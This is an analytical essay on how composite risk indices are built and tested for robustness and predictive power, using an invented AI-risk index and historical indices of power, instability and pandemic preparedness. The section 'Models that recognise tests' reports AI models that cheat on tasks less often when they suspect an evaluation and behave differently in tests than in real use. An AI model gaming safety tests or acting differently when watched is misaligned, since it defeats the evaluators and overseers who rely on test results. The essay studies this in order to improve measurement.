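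A few ranks can vary widely even when most are stable. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, calculated 5,000 versions of the index, which ranks 139 economies. The 90% range of ranks was less than ten places wide for 85 economies, but more than 20 places wide for seven. Brunei, officially 88th, had a range of 33 places. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. The auditors attribute the improvement to a stricter rule for excluding economies with too little data.

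A single correlation between the old and new rankings can hide changes in individual ranks. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, reports a rank correlation of 0.982 between its arithmetic and geometric versions. Italy still drops from 24th to 29th with the geometric version, because it scores 55 for its research environment and only 5 for professional readiness.

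A broader test used 47 versions of the Global Index on Responsible AI. Adams and colleagues report that geometric means changed the ranks most, even though the auditors had reduced their effect by first adding 50 to every pillar score. But the published ranges use only the 15 versions with linear normalisation and arithmetic means, and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. One stated reason is that the index has many zeros, which sharply lower a geometric mean. That is a fair argument against using geometric means for this index, but readers who see only the published ranges won't learn how much the choice mattered. Even with these exclusions, China, officially 42nd, ranges from 40th to 72nd.

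### Finding the choice that matters most

*Sensitivity analysis*, a guide for index builders, separates two steps that people often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the result varies, as the simulations above do. Sensitivity analysis then traces that variation to particular choices.

The standard variance-based measures are called Sobol indices. Let Y be the result, such as the change in the invented index from Year 2 to Year 3, and let X be one of the choices. V stands for variance and E for average:

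first-order effect of X = V[E(Y | X)] / V(Y)

total effect of X = E[V(Y | every choice except X)] / V(Y)

The first-order effect of a choice, X, is the share by which the variance would fall, on average, if the builders settled only X. The correlation ratio used by Paruolo and colleagues is the same measure applied to indicators. The total effect of X is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the builders settled everything except X. It includes interactions, in which the effect of X depends on another choice.

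Of the eight equally likely versions, the four with equal weights give an average change of +2.7 points, and the four that double the weight on the safeguards gap give an average of −3.2. The variance of those two averages is 8.6 and the variance of all eight changes is 21.5, so the first-order effect of the weights is 8.6 / 21.5 = 0.40.

| Choice | First-order effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
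| Capability scale | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The weights have nearly the same effect regardless of the other two choices, but the effect of switching means depends on the scale. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the change by about 6.7 points on the logarithmic scale. On the linear scale, it raises the change by 1.4 to 1.9 points, because capability's score more than quadruples and a geometric mean responds to proportional changes. The first-order measure for the choice of mean is small only because these opposite effects partly cancel. A builder who started from the linear version and altered one choice at a time would have concluded that the mean hardly matters.

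Disagreement about a choice is worth resolving if the choice has a large first-order effect, as the weights do here. If its total effect is near zero, people can stop arguing about it.

These formulas assume that the inputs vary independently. This holds for choices that a computer draws separately, but often not for indicators. In *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI models, one indicator has a first-order effect of 0.69 and a total effect of 0.48. This would be impossible if the inputs were independent, because the total effect includes the first-order effect. The paper acknowledges that the figures are only approximate, because the indicator correlates with another one.

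### Errors that every version shares

All eight versions of the invented index use 220 as the number of serious incidents in Year 3. If the true number was still 300 and journalists had lost interest, risk would rise in seven of the eight versions instead of three. Readers couldn't detect this error by comparing the versions, because it would affect all of them.

Analysts can include data error in a simulation if they know roughly how large it is, for instance by drawing the incident count from the range 220 to 300. The audits of INFORM and the Global Innovation Index both assumed error-free data.

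Varying the weights cannot show the effect of a missing dimension. The invented index leaves out mass unemployment, for example, and no set of weights can bring it in. A bad indicator can make an index look more reliable. The share of company reports that mention AI risk has risen so steeply that an index built on it would go up under almost any weights or scale, although the share partly reflects attention to AI risk rather than the danger itself. The OECD handbook warns that advanced methods cannot produce good results from inaccurate data, and that an index is weak if its indicators don't fit the concept.

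### Simpler checks

Some useful checks need only a spreadsheet. One is to drop each indicator in turn. In the invented index's first version, Year 2 scores 50 whichever indicator goes, so only Year 3 changes:

| Indicator dropped | Year 3 | Change from Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | +3.3 |
| Capability | 43.3 | −6.7 |
| Incidents | 61.1 | +11.1 |
| Safeguards gap | 62.8 | +12.8 |
| Rivalry | 46.1 | −3.9 |

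The rise depends on both capability and rivalry, so a sceptic should start with how the builders measured those two. Single indicators usually matter less in a larger index. Adams and colleagues report that when the auditors of the Global Index on Responsible AI dropped its most influential indicator, low-carbon electricity, the ranks shifted by a total of only 34 places. Dropping one indicator at a time can miss a flaw that two indicators share, because one of them always stays in. Dropping all indicators from the same data source together would catch more of these flaws.

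Analysts can also remove one expert at a time and recalculate the combined result, which is a step in *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement*. Suppose the invented index has a panel of three experts, who all rated rivalry at 3 in Year 2 and gave it 5, 5 and 2 in Year 3, an average of 4. With all three, the index rises by 3.3 points. Without one of the experts who gave a 5, the Year 3 average falls to 3.5 and the index rises by only 0.2 points. Without the expert who gave a 2, the average is 5 and the index rises by 9.6 points.

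A better, though expensive, test of the ratings is to have a second team score the same evidence with the same rubric, without seeing the first team's scores. With equal weights and an arithmetic mean, one step on either of the invented index's ratings changes the index by 6.3 points, nearly twice the change from Year 2 to Year 3. If the second team gave rivalry a 3 in Year 3 instead of a 4, the index would fall from 50 in Year 2 to 47.1 in Year 3 instead of rising.

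The Global Index on Responsible AI has a public repository with its survey data and scoring script, so anyone can check the arithmetic or try other weights. But rerunning the script won't reveal mistakes that researchers made when they judged the evidence. To find those, a second team has to go back to the laws and policies themselves, and ideally search for them independently, because the first team may have missed some.

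## How well comparable indices have predicted events

The only way to show whether an index works as a warning is to test its predictive validity by checking its scores against later events. It can be useless for this purpose even if it gives the same result under every reasonable set of weights.

Testing whether an index predicts events requires scores from before the outcome, a record of outcomes that doesn't depend on the index, and a baseline such as guessing or assuming that next year will resemble this one. Accuracy alone proves little when events are rare. If civil war starts in 2% of countries each year, predicting peace for every country is right 98% of the time.

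A short series is even weaker evidence. With equal weights and capability on its logarithmic scale, the invented index scored 34.2 in Year 1, followed by 300 serious incidents in Year 2, and 50 in Year 2, followed by 220 in Year 3. The correlation between the score and the next year's incidents is −1, but only because any two points lie on a straight line. Researchers who study wars, failing states and epidemics have had far more cases to work with.

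### National power

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is the standard measure of states' material power in research on war. It has six components, which *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) lists in a study of disputes between states. The index takes a state's share of the world total for each component and averages the six shares. These two states are imaginary:

| Share of world total | State A | State B |
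|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 10% | 2% |
| Military spending | 2% | 10% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 4% | 6% |
| Total population | 10% | 1% |
| Urban population | 6% | 1% |
| **CINC score** | **0.06** | **0.04** |

Researchers usually compare two states by dividing one state's score by the sum of both scores. This "capability ratio" is 0.6 for State A, so A looks stronger than State B, although B spends 25 times as much per soldier.

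Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The ratio did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same underlying data. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, the model uses the six components as separate predictors, and the score is the probability that one state would win if the two fought.

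The new measure improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the old one. The old measure's improvement was tiny, so the new one may still leave most outcomes unexplained. But both used the same underlying data, which makes the comparison unusually informative about aggregation. The components contained information about who would win, and averaging them lost most of it.

The choice of measure also affected what researchers concluded about war. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study with their own measure, they got a different answer about which balance of power makes conflict most likely. In 18 other analyses that controlled for power, their measure usually improved the models' fit, including on data not used to estimate them.

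*The Power of Nations* (Michael Beckley, 2018) criticised CINC for counting gross resources and ignoring the cost of feeding, governing and protecting a population. Suppose two countries each have an economy of $1 trillion, but the first has a billion people and the second has 20 million. If bare subsistence costs $700 per person (an illustrative figure), the first has $300 billion left over and the second has $986 billion. CINC would still give the first country a large bonus for its population. Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person, which would make the second country 50 times as powerful as the first. Other researchers subtract the cost of subsistence, as in the example.

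An AI index makes the same mistake if it counts a country's safety researchers without asking how many AI systems they have to check.

### A model of political instability

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics with CIA funding, chose its variables by how well they predicted events. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers civil wars, genocides and sudden adverse regime changes from 1955 to 2003, with overlapping events merged into 141 episodes. A new episode began in only 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

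Because onsets of instability are rare, the study used a method from medical research. It matched each onset with three stable countries from the same region, then compared all four countries two years before the onset. For example, if an African country became unstable in 1969, the study compared its 1967 data with that of three African countries that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971. This matching produced 117 usable onsets and 351 controls.

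After testing a large number of variables, they kept four:

| Variable | Comparison | Ratio of the odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with bitter factions, against full autocracy | 37 |
| Conflict nearby | Armed conflict in four or more neighbours, against fewer | 22 |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against the 25th | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | High levels against at least one minority, against none | 1.9 |

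The two largest ratios are very uncertain. The one for partial democracies with factions could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 101.

Goldstone and colleagues' four-variable model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the controls. On nearly the same cases, a model using ten variables from James Fearon and David Laitin's influential model of civil war correctly classified 71% of each. Neural networks did not predict substantially better than the four variables, although Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a complicated model.

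Another test simulated the forecasts of an analyst who started in 1994 and forecast each year up to 2004, using only earlier data to set the coefficients. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 happened in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years before.

The model also produced 233 false alarms. It flagged about 25 countries a year, and on average fewer than two of them had an onset in the year it forecast. The flagged countries still had onsets at about four times the average rate. Some false alarms were only early, since the researchers estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth have an onset within five years. The model classified 81% of cases correctly. Predicting stability everywhere would have been correct in 98% of cases but would have missed every onset.

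The test was easier than it sounds, because the imaginary analyst already had the right four variables, which the researchers had chosen using data that ran to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from the original data. The model put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in the decade of that test and had been relatively poor since. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. Choosing the variables with hindsight may also have inflated the model's accuracy in the test decade.

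### The Fragile States Index before the Arab uprisings

The Fund for Peace, an American non-profit, builds the Fragile States Index (the Failed States Index until 2014) more like a typical composite. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on 12 indicators of social, economic and political pressure, then adds the scores, so the worst possible total is 120. It weights the indicators equally instead of basing the weights on a record of which states collapsed.

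The 2010 Failed States Index came out a few months before the Arab uprisings began. According to al-bab's *Failed States Index* (2010), it moved Syria from "in danger" to the milder category "borderline" and ranked it 48th, beside Egypt. Neither Libya nor Tunisia was among the Arab countries in the three worst categories.

The Failed States Index registered crises after they had begun. *The Failed States Index 2012* (2012) lists Libya as the country that had worsened most. In The Fund for Peace's *The Failed States Index Rankings 2013* (2013), Syria is 21st, Libya 54th and Tunisia joint 83rd. Syria had by then been at war for about two years, yet it ranked as less fragile than Kenya, Niger and Burundi. Such results are possible because the index is a plain sum of 12 indicators, and even a civil war doesn't push all of them to their maximum.

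Haken (2013), writing for the Fund for Peace, argued that "the trends were there to be seen" before the Arab Spring uprisings, but did not claim that the organisation's method could have predicted them. Scores for human rights and group grievance had been getting steadily worse, and the regional average for state legitimacy worsened sharply in November 2010, a month before the protests in Tunisia. This is a good argument for publishing component scores, but it is weak evidence of a missed warning, because nobody had said in advance how large a jump should count as an alarm, or worked out how often similar jumps were not followed by an uprising.

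Almost everyone failed to predict the uprisings. *Can We Map State Instability?* (2014) found that other indices, including the World Bank's ratings of political stability, did little better on Syria and Libya. Brookings' *Libya's Startling Failure* reports that Libya had looked stable to most observers until a few weeks before its revolt. The Task Force's model would probably have done poorly too, because it rates full autocracy as the safest type of regime and the uprisings broke out in autocracies.

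After a surprise like this, people look for a missing variable. *Did We See It Coming?* (Werrell, Femia and Sternberg, 2015) examined whether the index had properly included climate and natural resources before the uprisings in Syria and Egypt. Drought may well have contributed to the uprisings, but a variable that explains one surprise could fail to predict events everywhere else. Most of the variables that Goldstone and colleagues tried had a plausible theory behind them but didn't improve the forecasts.

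### Pandemic preparedness

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. It ranked the United States first, but more than a million Americans then died of the disease.

Early statistical tests also found that the index predicted deaths poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index's scores with deaths per million in the first half of 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have somewhat more deaths. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization assessment of countries' health security. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, so checking the index against similar measures, as the OECD handbook recommends, would have been falsely reassuring.

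Later researchers questioned the death counts. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries 300 days after their first reported case, holding income constant. The table shows the factor by which death rates changed with each extra 10% on the Global Health Security Index. A figure below 1 means a lower death rate.

| Deaths counted | Ratio | Margin of error |
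|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

Both corrections make sense. COVID-19 was most dangerous to old people, and well-prepared countries tend to have older populations. They also count their dead more completely. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) similarly attributes most of the reversed relationship to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started earlier.

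The result also depended on the date of the test. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person (a correlation of −0.55).

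The index predicted outcomes better than its early critics thought, but not well. Even with both corrections, the association is modest, and the margin of error barely excludes no effect, if at all. The Joint External Evaluation's measure of the ability to detect outbreaks had a stronger association with fewer deaths (a ratio of 0.73), so a single relevant component may predict better than a broad total. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the differences between countries as incompletely explained.

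The corrections are sensible but also open to suspicion, because researchers looked for them after an embarrassing result and might have looked less hard if the first correlation had come out as expected. Builders of an AI index could avoid this suspicion by publishing, along with the first scores, the outcome they will test against, the corrections they will apply and the date of the test.

### Why some predicted better

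The best evidence favours choosing and weighting variables by their relationship to outcomes. Carroll and Kenkel kept CINC's data and changed only how the score was calculated, which greatly improved the predictions. Most AI indices are weighted by convention or expert opinion, which makes them more like CINC or the Fragile States Index than like the Task Force's model.

Using few inputs is a good rule when outcomes are scarce. With 117 onsets and a hundred variables, a model could fit the past almost perfectly by picking up coincidences. With thousands of outcomes, a more complicated model may be worth using.

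Testing a model on unseen data can reveal that it has learned coincidences. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (2000) describes such tests as the generally accepted "gold standard". Statistical significance is a poor substitute for them. *The perils of policy by p-value* compared the significance of the variables in two influential models of civil war with their predictive power, and found that significance could be a misleading guide to which variables help prediction. Passing a test once is not enough, as the Task Force's model shows, because the world can change afterwards.

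### An index of events that have never happened

None of this can be done for an index of AI catastrophe, because the Task Force's method compares onsets with controls and no AI catastrophe has occurred. Every set of weights therefore fits the record equally well, as does a model that always predicts no catastrophe.

Ten years without a catastrophe would also not rule out a high annual risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 26% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years. Forecast-based indices have the same problem.

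Conflict researchers face a milder version of the same difficulty. Mueller and Rauh, in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, say it is extremely hard to predict the start of conflict in previously peaceful countries. They made some progress by extracting topics from 3.8 million newspaper articles, but they could train their model on wars that had broken out in other countries. An AI risk index can't be fitted to past catastrophes in the same way, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

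Index builders can instead test their scores against events that do happen:

| Outcome | What the index would score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Countries or companies | Better reporting raises the count |
| Successful attacks that used AI | Countries or AI models | Investigators may not know whether the attackers used AI |
| Breaches of safety commitments | Companies | A company that promises little has little to break |

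An index that scores countries, companies or models can be tested on many more cases than one that scores the whole world. If a world-level index had a true correlation of 0.5 with some yearly outcome, its builders would need about 29 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, even if each year were independent of the last.

Incidents are the easiest outcome to test first, but the invented index already includes them. Its builders would have to remove them before using the score to predict next year's count. Otherwise, the index would look predictive partly because bad years often follow bad years. They should also check whether the remaining dimensions predict next year's count better than simply repeating this year's.

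A suitable test of the AI company ratings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute would be whether companies with low grades go on to break more of their promises. The share of checkable promises that a company broke, published with the number of checkable promises, would be a fairer measure than a count of breaches. A count would favour companies that make vague promises, because nobody can break a promise that "we may consider" something. Companies may also hide breaches, and there are few companies to compare. With the nine in the AI Safety Index, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

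An index could still predict everyday harms well and catastrophes badly. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* used two decades of detailed data on violence in Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors. Its models reliably identified the places where violence was persistently high, but predicted new outbreaks poorly. An index fitted to AI incidents might likewise identify where fraud and deepfakes are already common. Its builders should therefore separately test how well it predicts new kinds of event, such as the first AI-assisted attack to shut down a country's hospitals. If it can't predict those, there is little reason to trust its predictions of a catastrophe, which would also be unprecedented.

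## What makes AI hard to index

AI is hard to index partly because its indicators can go out of date within a year. The indices of war, instability and health used indicators whose meaning changed slowly. Infant mortality, one of the four variables in the Task Force's model, meant much the same in 2003 as in 1955.

Defenders of an imperfect index have a reasonable reply. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy still shows whether its owner is gaining weight:

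measured change = true change + change in the error

If an index's error stays the same over time, the change in the index is still correct even though its level is wrong. Using the index only to track trends therefore solves only the difficulties that cause a constant error.

### Tests that wear out

Most AI benchmarks, or standard tests, last a few years at best. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) recounts how companies stopped reporting results on MMLU, once the usual test of general knowledge, after scores levelled off.

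METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted a measure that would last longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had 13 AI models attempt the same tasks. They estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, which is the invented index's indicator for capability. The best models' time horizon was about 50 minutes and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

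It now doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and the best public models reach 27 hours. At that pace they would pass the invented index's fixed ceiling of 64 hours in about four and a half months.

METR's task suite also has too few long tasks to measure recent models precisely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because only 19 tasks in the suite were longer than eight hours. On the invented index's logarithmic scale, that interval runs from 40 to 101 points. With equal weights, this gives the total a 15-point range of uncertainty, compared with a change of 3.3 points from Year 2 to Year 3.

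METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Cotra also wonders whether the concept still applies to projects that take weeks, since people can usually divide those into shorter tasks. An AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might then manage much larger projects.

An index that uses only tasks a computer can score could also overstate how quickly AI is learning to run research by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's newer tasks include some that need judgement, such as designing a useful test for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests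 useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it in a year.

The time horizon is still good evidence for the bathroom-scale reply that a measure with a constant error can track change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A large systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On the invented index's logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.3 would shift every year's capability score by 20 points without affecting the changes between years.

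If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner, the resulting error might not cancel out. The long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon might not represent equal gains in capability, even if the horizon is measured accurately. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, equal proportional increases were close to equal in difficulty, which is reassuring for an index that starts at one hour. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units that represent equal gains.

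### Linking old tests to new ones

When a test wears out, its replacement starts a new series. Statistical linking joins the two by using models that took both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks with the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

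The table applies the formula to two invented tests, both with a = 4. The capabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are the published estimates, and the third model is invented.

| | GPT-4 (1.60) | GPT-5 (2.65) | Later model (3.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test, difficulty 2 | 17% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Newer test, difficulty 3 | 0.4% | 20% | 88% |

The older test barely separates GPT-5 from the later model, and the newer one would have been useless for models weaker than GPT-4. Together they cover the whole range. No model needs a score on every test, and Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test.

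This is probably the best available remedy for worn-out tests, but it has several weaknesses:

- It reduces capability to one number, although some models are better at programming and others at understanding images.
- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence, which is double counting again.
- Few models do well on the newest tests, so the estimates of their difficulty are rough and probably too high.
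- The equal steps come from the assumed S-shaped curve, so linking doesn't answer Lewis's objection.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without acceleration. An index builder could use such an alarm as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't add it directly to a risk score.

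Linked scores are comparable only if the sets of tests overlap enough. Anthropic built its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing that version's scores directly with the public ones. The builders of a risk index could limit the linking to tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, if enough models have taken several of them.

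### Computing power as a stand-in

Measuring the computing power used to train a model seems to avoid the need for tests. Developers can count the operations, and the counts are comparable from year to year. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI law, it called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, were trained with fewer than 10^26 FLOPs. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

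Compute is still relevant. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov observed that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 operations. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that it falls sixfold each year. At that rate, developers could do with 10^25 operations what had taken 10^26 about 15 months earlier, so the lower threshold would soon have the same problem.

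A steady count therefore does not measure capability consistently. Index builders could correct for better algorithms, but the size of the correction is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got central estimates from 4 to 20 times a year, depending on which family of models they used for calibration. Over three years, the correction would multiply compute by between 64 and 8,000.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, along with other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's response. The last column is Anthropic's linked capability index.

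| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is well behind o3 in capability, and three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss have capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. Loss may still be useful beside a capability index, because it can show progress in the first stage of training before anyone has done the second.

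### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A safety score from such a test may show only how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% once the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results tentative.

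Suppose a model consistently cheats on 34% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and 7% of those it does. If it recognises 10% of tests one year and 90% the next, its measured cheating rate falls from 31% to 10%, even though its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed. An index would record this as a large improvement in safety.

Models' tendency to recognise safety tests can change quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly the American rate within a few months. A bathroom scale that is always wrong by the same amount still shows changes in weight, but the error in safety test scores isn't constant, so the same reasoning fails for comparisons over time and between countries.

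Builders also can't subtract a fixed amount, because the error can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. Some models may do badly because they misunderstand what the testers want.

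The best remedy is to measure the gap between test results and real-use results directly, as OpenAI has begun to do. An index could report the two side by side and count an improvement only if it appears in both. However, AI companies hold nearly all the data on real use.

### Secrecy and missing data

The most capable models are often unavailable to anyone outside the companies that built them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

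If internal models were always three months ahead of public ones, an index of public models would be late but would still show the right trend. But a company that becomes worried about a model, or wants to keep it for its own research, may delay its release. The index would then level off as the danger rose. Military AI is even harder to index, because governments classify it and may never release anything that would let outsiders estimate how far ahead it is.

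Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they can't always publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

These gaps are not random. Standard methods of filling in missing data work best when the reason for a gap is unrelated to the missing value. If a company runs four tests, with risk scores of 20, 30, 60 and 90, and publishes only the two lowest, the published average is 25, while the true average is 50. Filling the gaps with the published average leaves it at 25.

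Mushkani's method of scoring unknowns at both extremes would give a range from 12.5 to 62.5. That range contains the true score but is too wide to be much use in a ranking. If the index's builders use only the worst case, the company has a reason to publish more. But the score then partly measures secrecy, so a careful company that publishes nothing could look less safe than a careless one that publishes everything.

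METR's arrangement suggests a better approach. METR had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Its main conclusions also survived redaction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central one as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Index developers could use that estimate and its interval without seeing the redacted evidence.

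Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting three figures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its internal risk teams have. The figures would be most useful if every leading company published them. As long as publication is voluntary, a company can stop when the numbers become alarming, so index builders should treat a series that suddenly ends as a warning.

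### Rare extremes and dangerous combinations

An average describes ordinary conditions, but the worst harm may come from a rare failure. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average. The rate was close to zero in almost every test, and two tests accounted for most of the cheating. Anyone who wants to prevent the cheating needs to know about those two tests.

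Capability scores have a similar problem, because the level of reliability that matters depends on who is using the model. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably. An employer who wants dependable work would count only those four, while all 14 matter for an attacker who can keep trying.

A yearly average can hide a short crisis between states. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. Suppose the invented index's experts rated rivalry every day, and gave it a 5 during a 13-day crisis and a 2 for the rest of the year. The average rating would be 2.1, and the crisis would add only 0.7 points to an equally weighted index. Experts who rate the whole year at once might give the crisis more weight, but the rubric would have to specify how much.

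The crisis would also add the same 0.7 points no matter how capable AI was. That seems wrong if, for example, both governments use AI to watch for attacks and suggest responses. A false alarm that officials would normally question could start a war during a crisis.

The error from leaving such a combination out of an index also changes over time. Multiplying the capability and rivalry scores, each divided by 100, gives 0.25 in Year 2 (0.5 × 0.5) and 0.62 in Year 3 (0.833 × 0.75). The product becomes two and a half times as large, while the equal-weight average rises by 3.3 points. If the danger depends mainly on the product, the index understates the danger more each year that both scores rise.

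A simple remedy is to publish each dimension's peak as well as its average, and to add an alarm for certain combinations of scores. An alarm triggered when capability and rivalry both exceed 70 would go off only in Year 3. The threshold is arbitrary, but better safeguards or fewer incidents couldn't switch the alarm off. Builders could also ask forecasters to estimate the chance of a combination directly, such as two nuclear powers having a military crisis next year in which an AI system gives a false warning. These estimates would need wide margins of error because forecasters have no record of such events to learn from.

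### When one state's defence alarms another

In Cox's analysis, attackers respond to defences by choosing softer targets. States also respond to each other, which can change whether an indicator should count as good or bad.

If a country greatly improved its defences against AI-driven cyberattacks, its own officials would count that as lower risk. Officials in a rival country might worry that the first country could now launch cyberattacks without fearing retaliation, and build more cyberweapons in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Concern about it led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences by treaty in 1972, since effective defences could have made a first strike more tempting.

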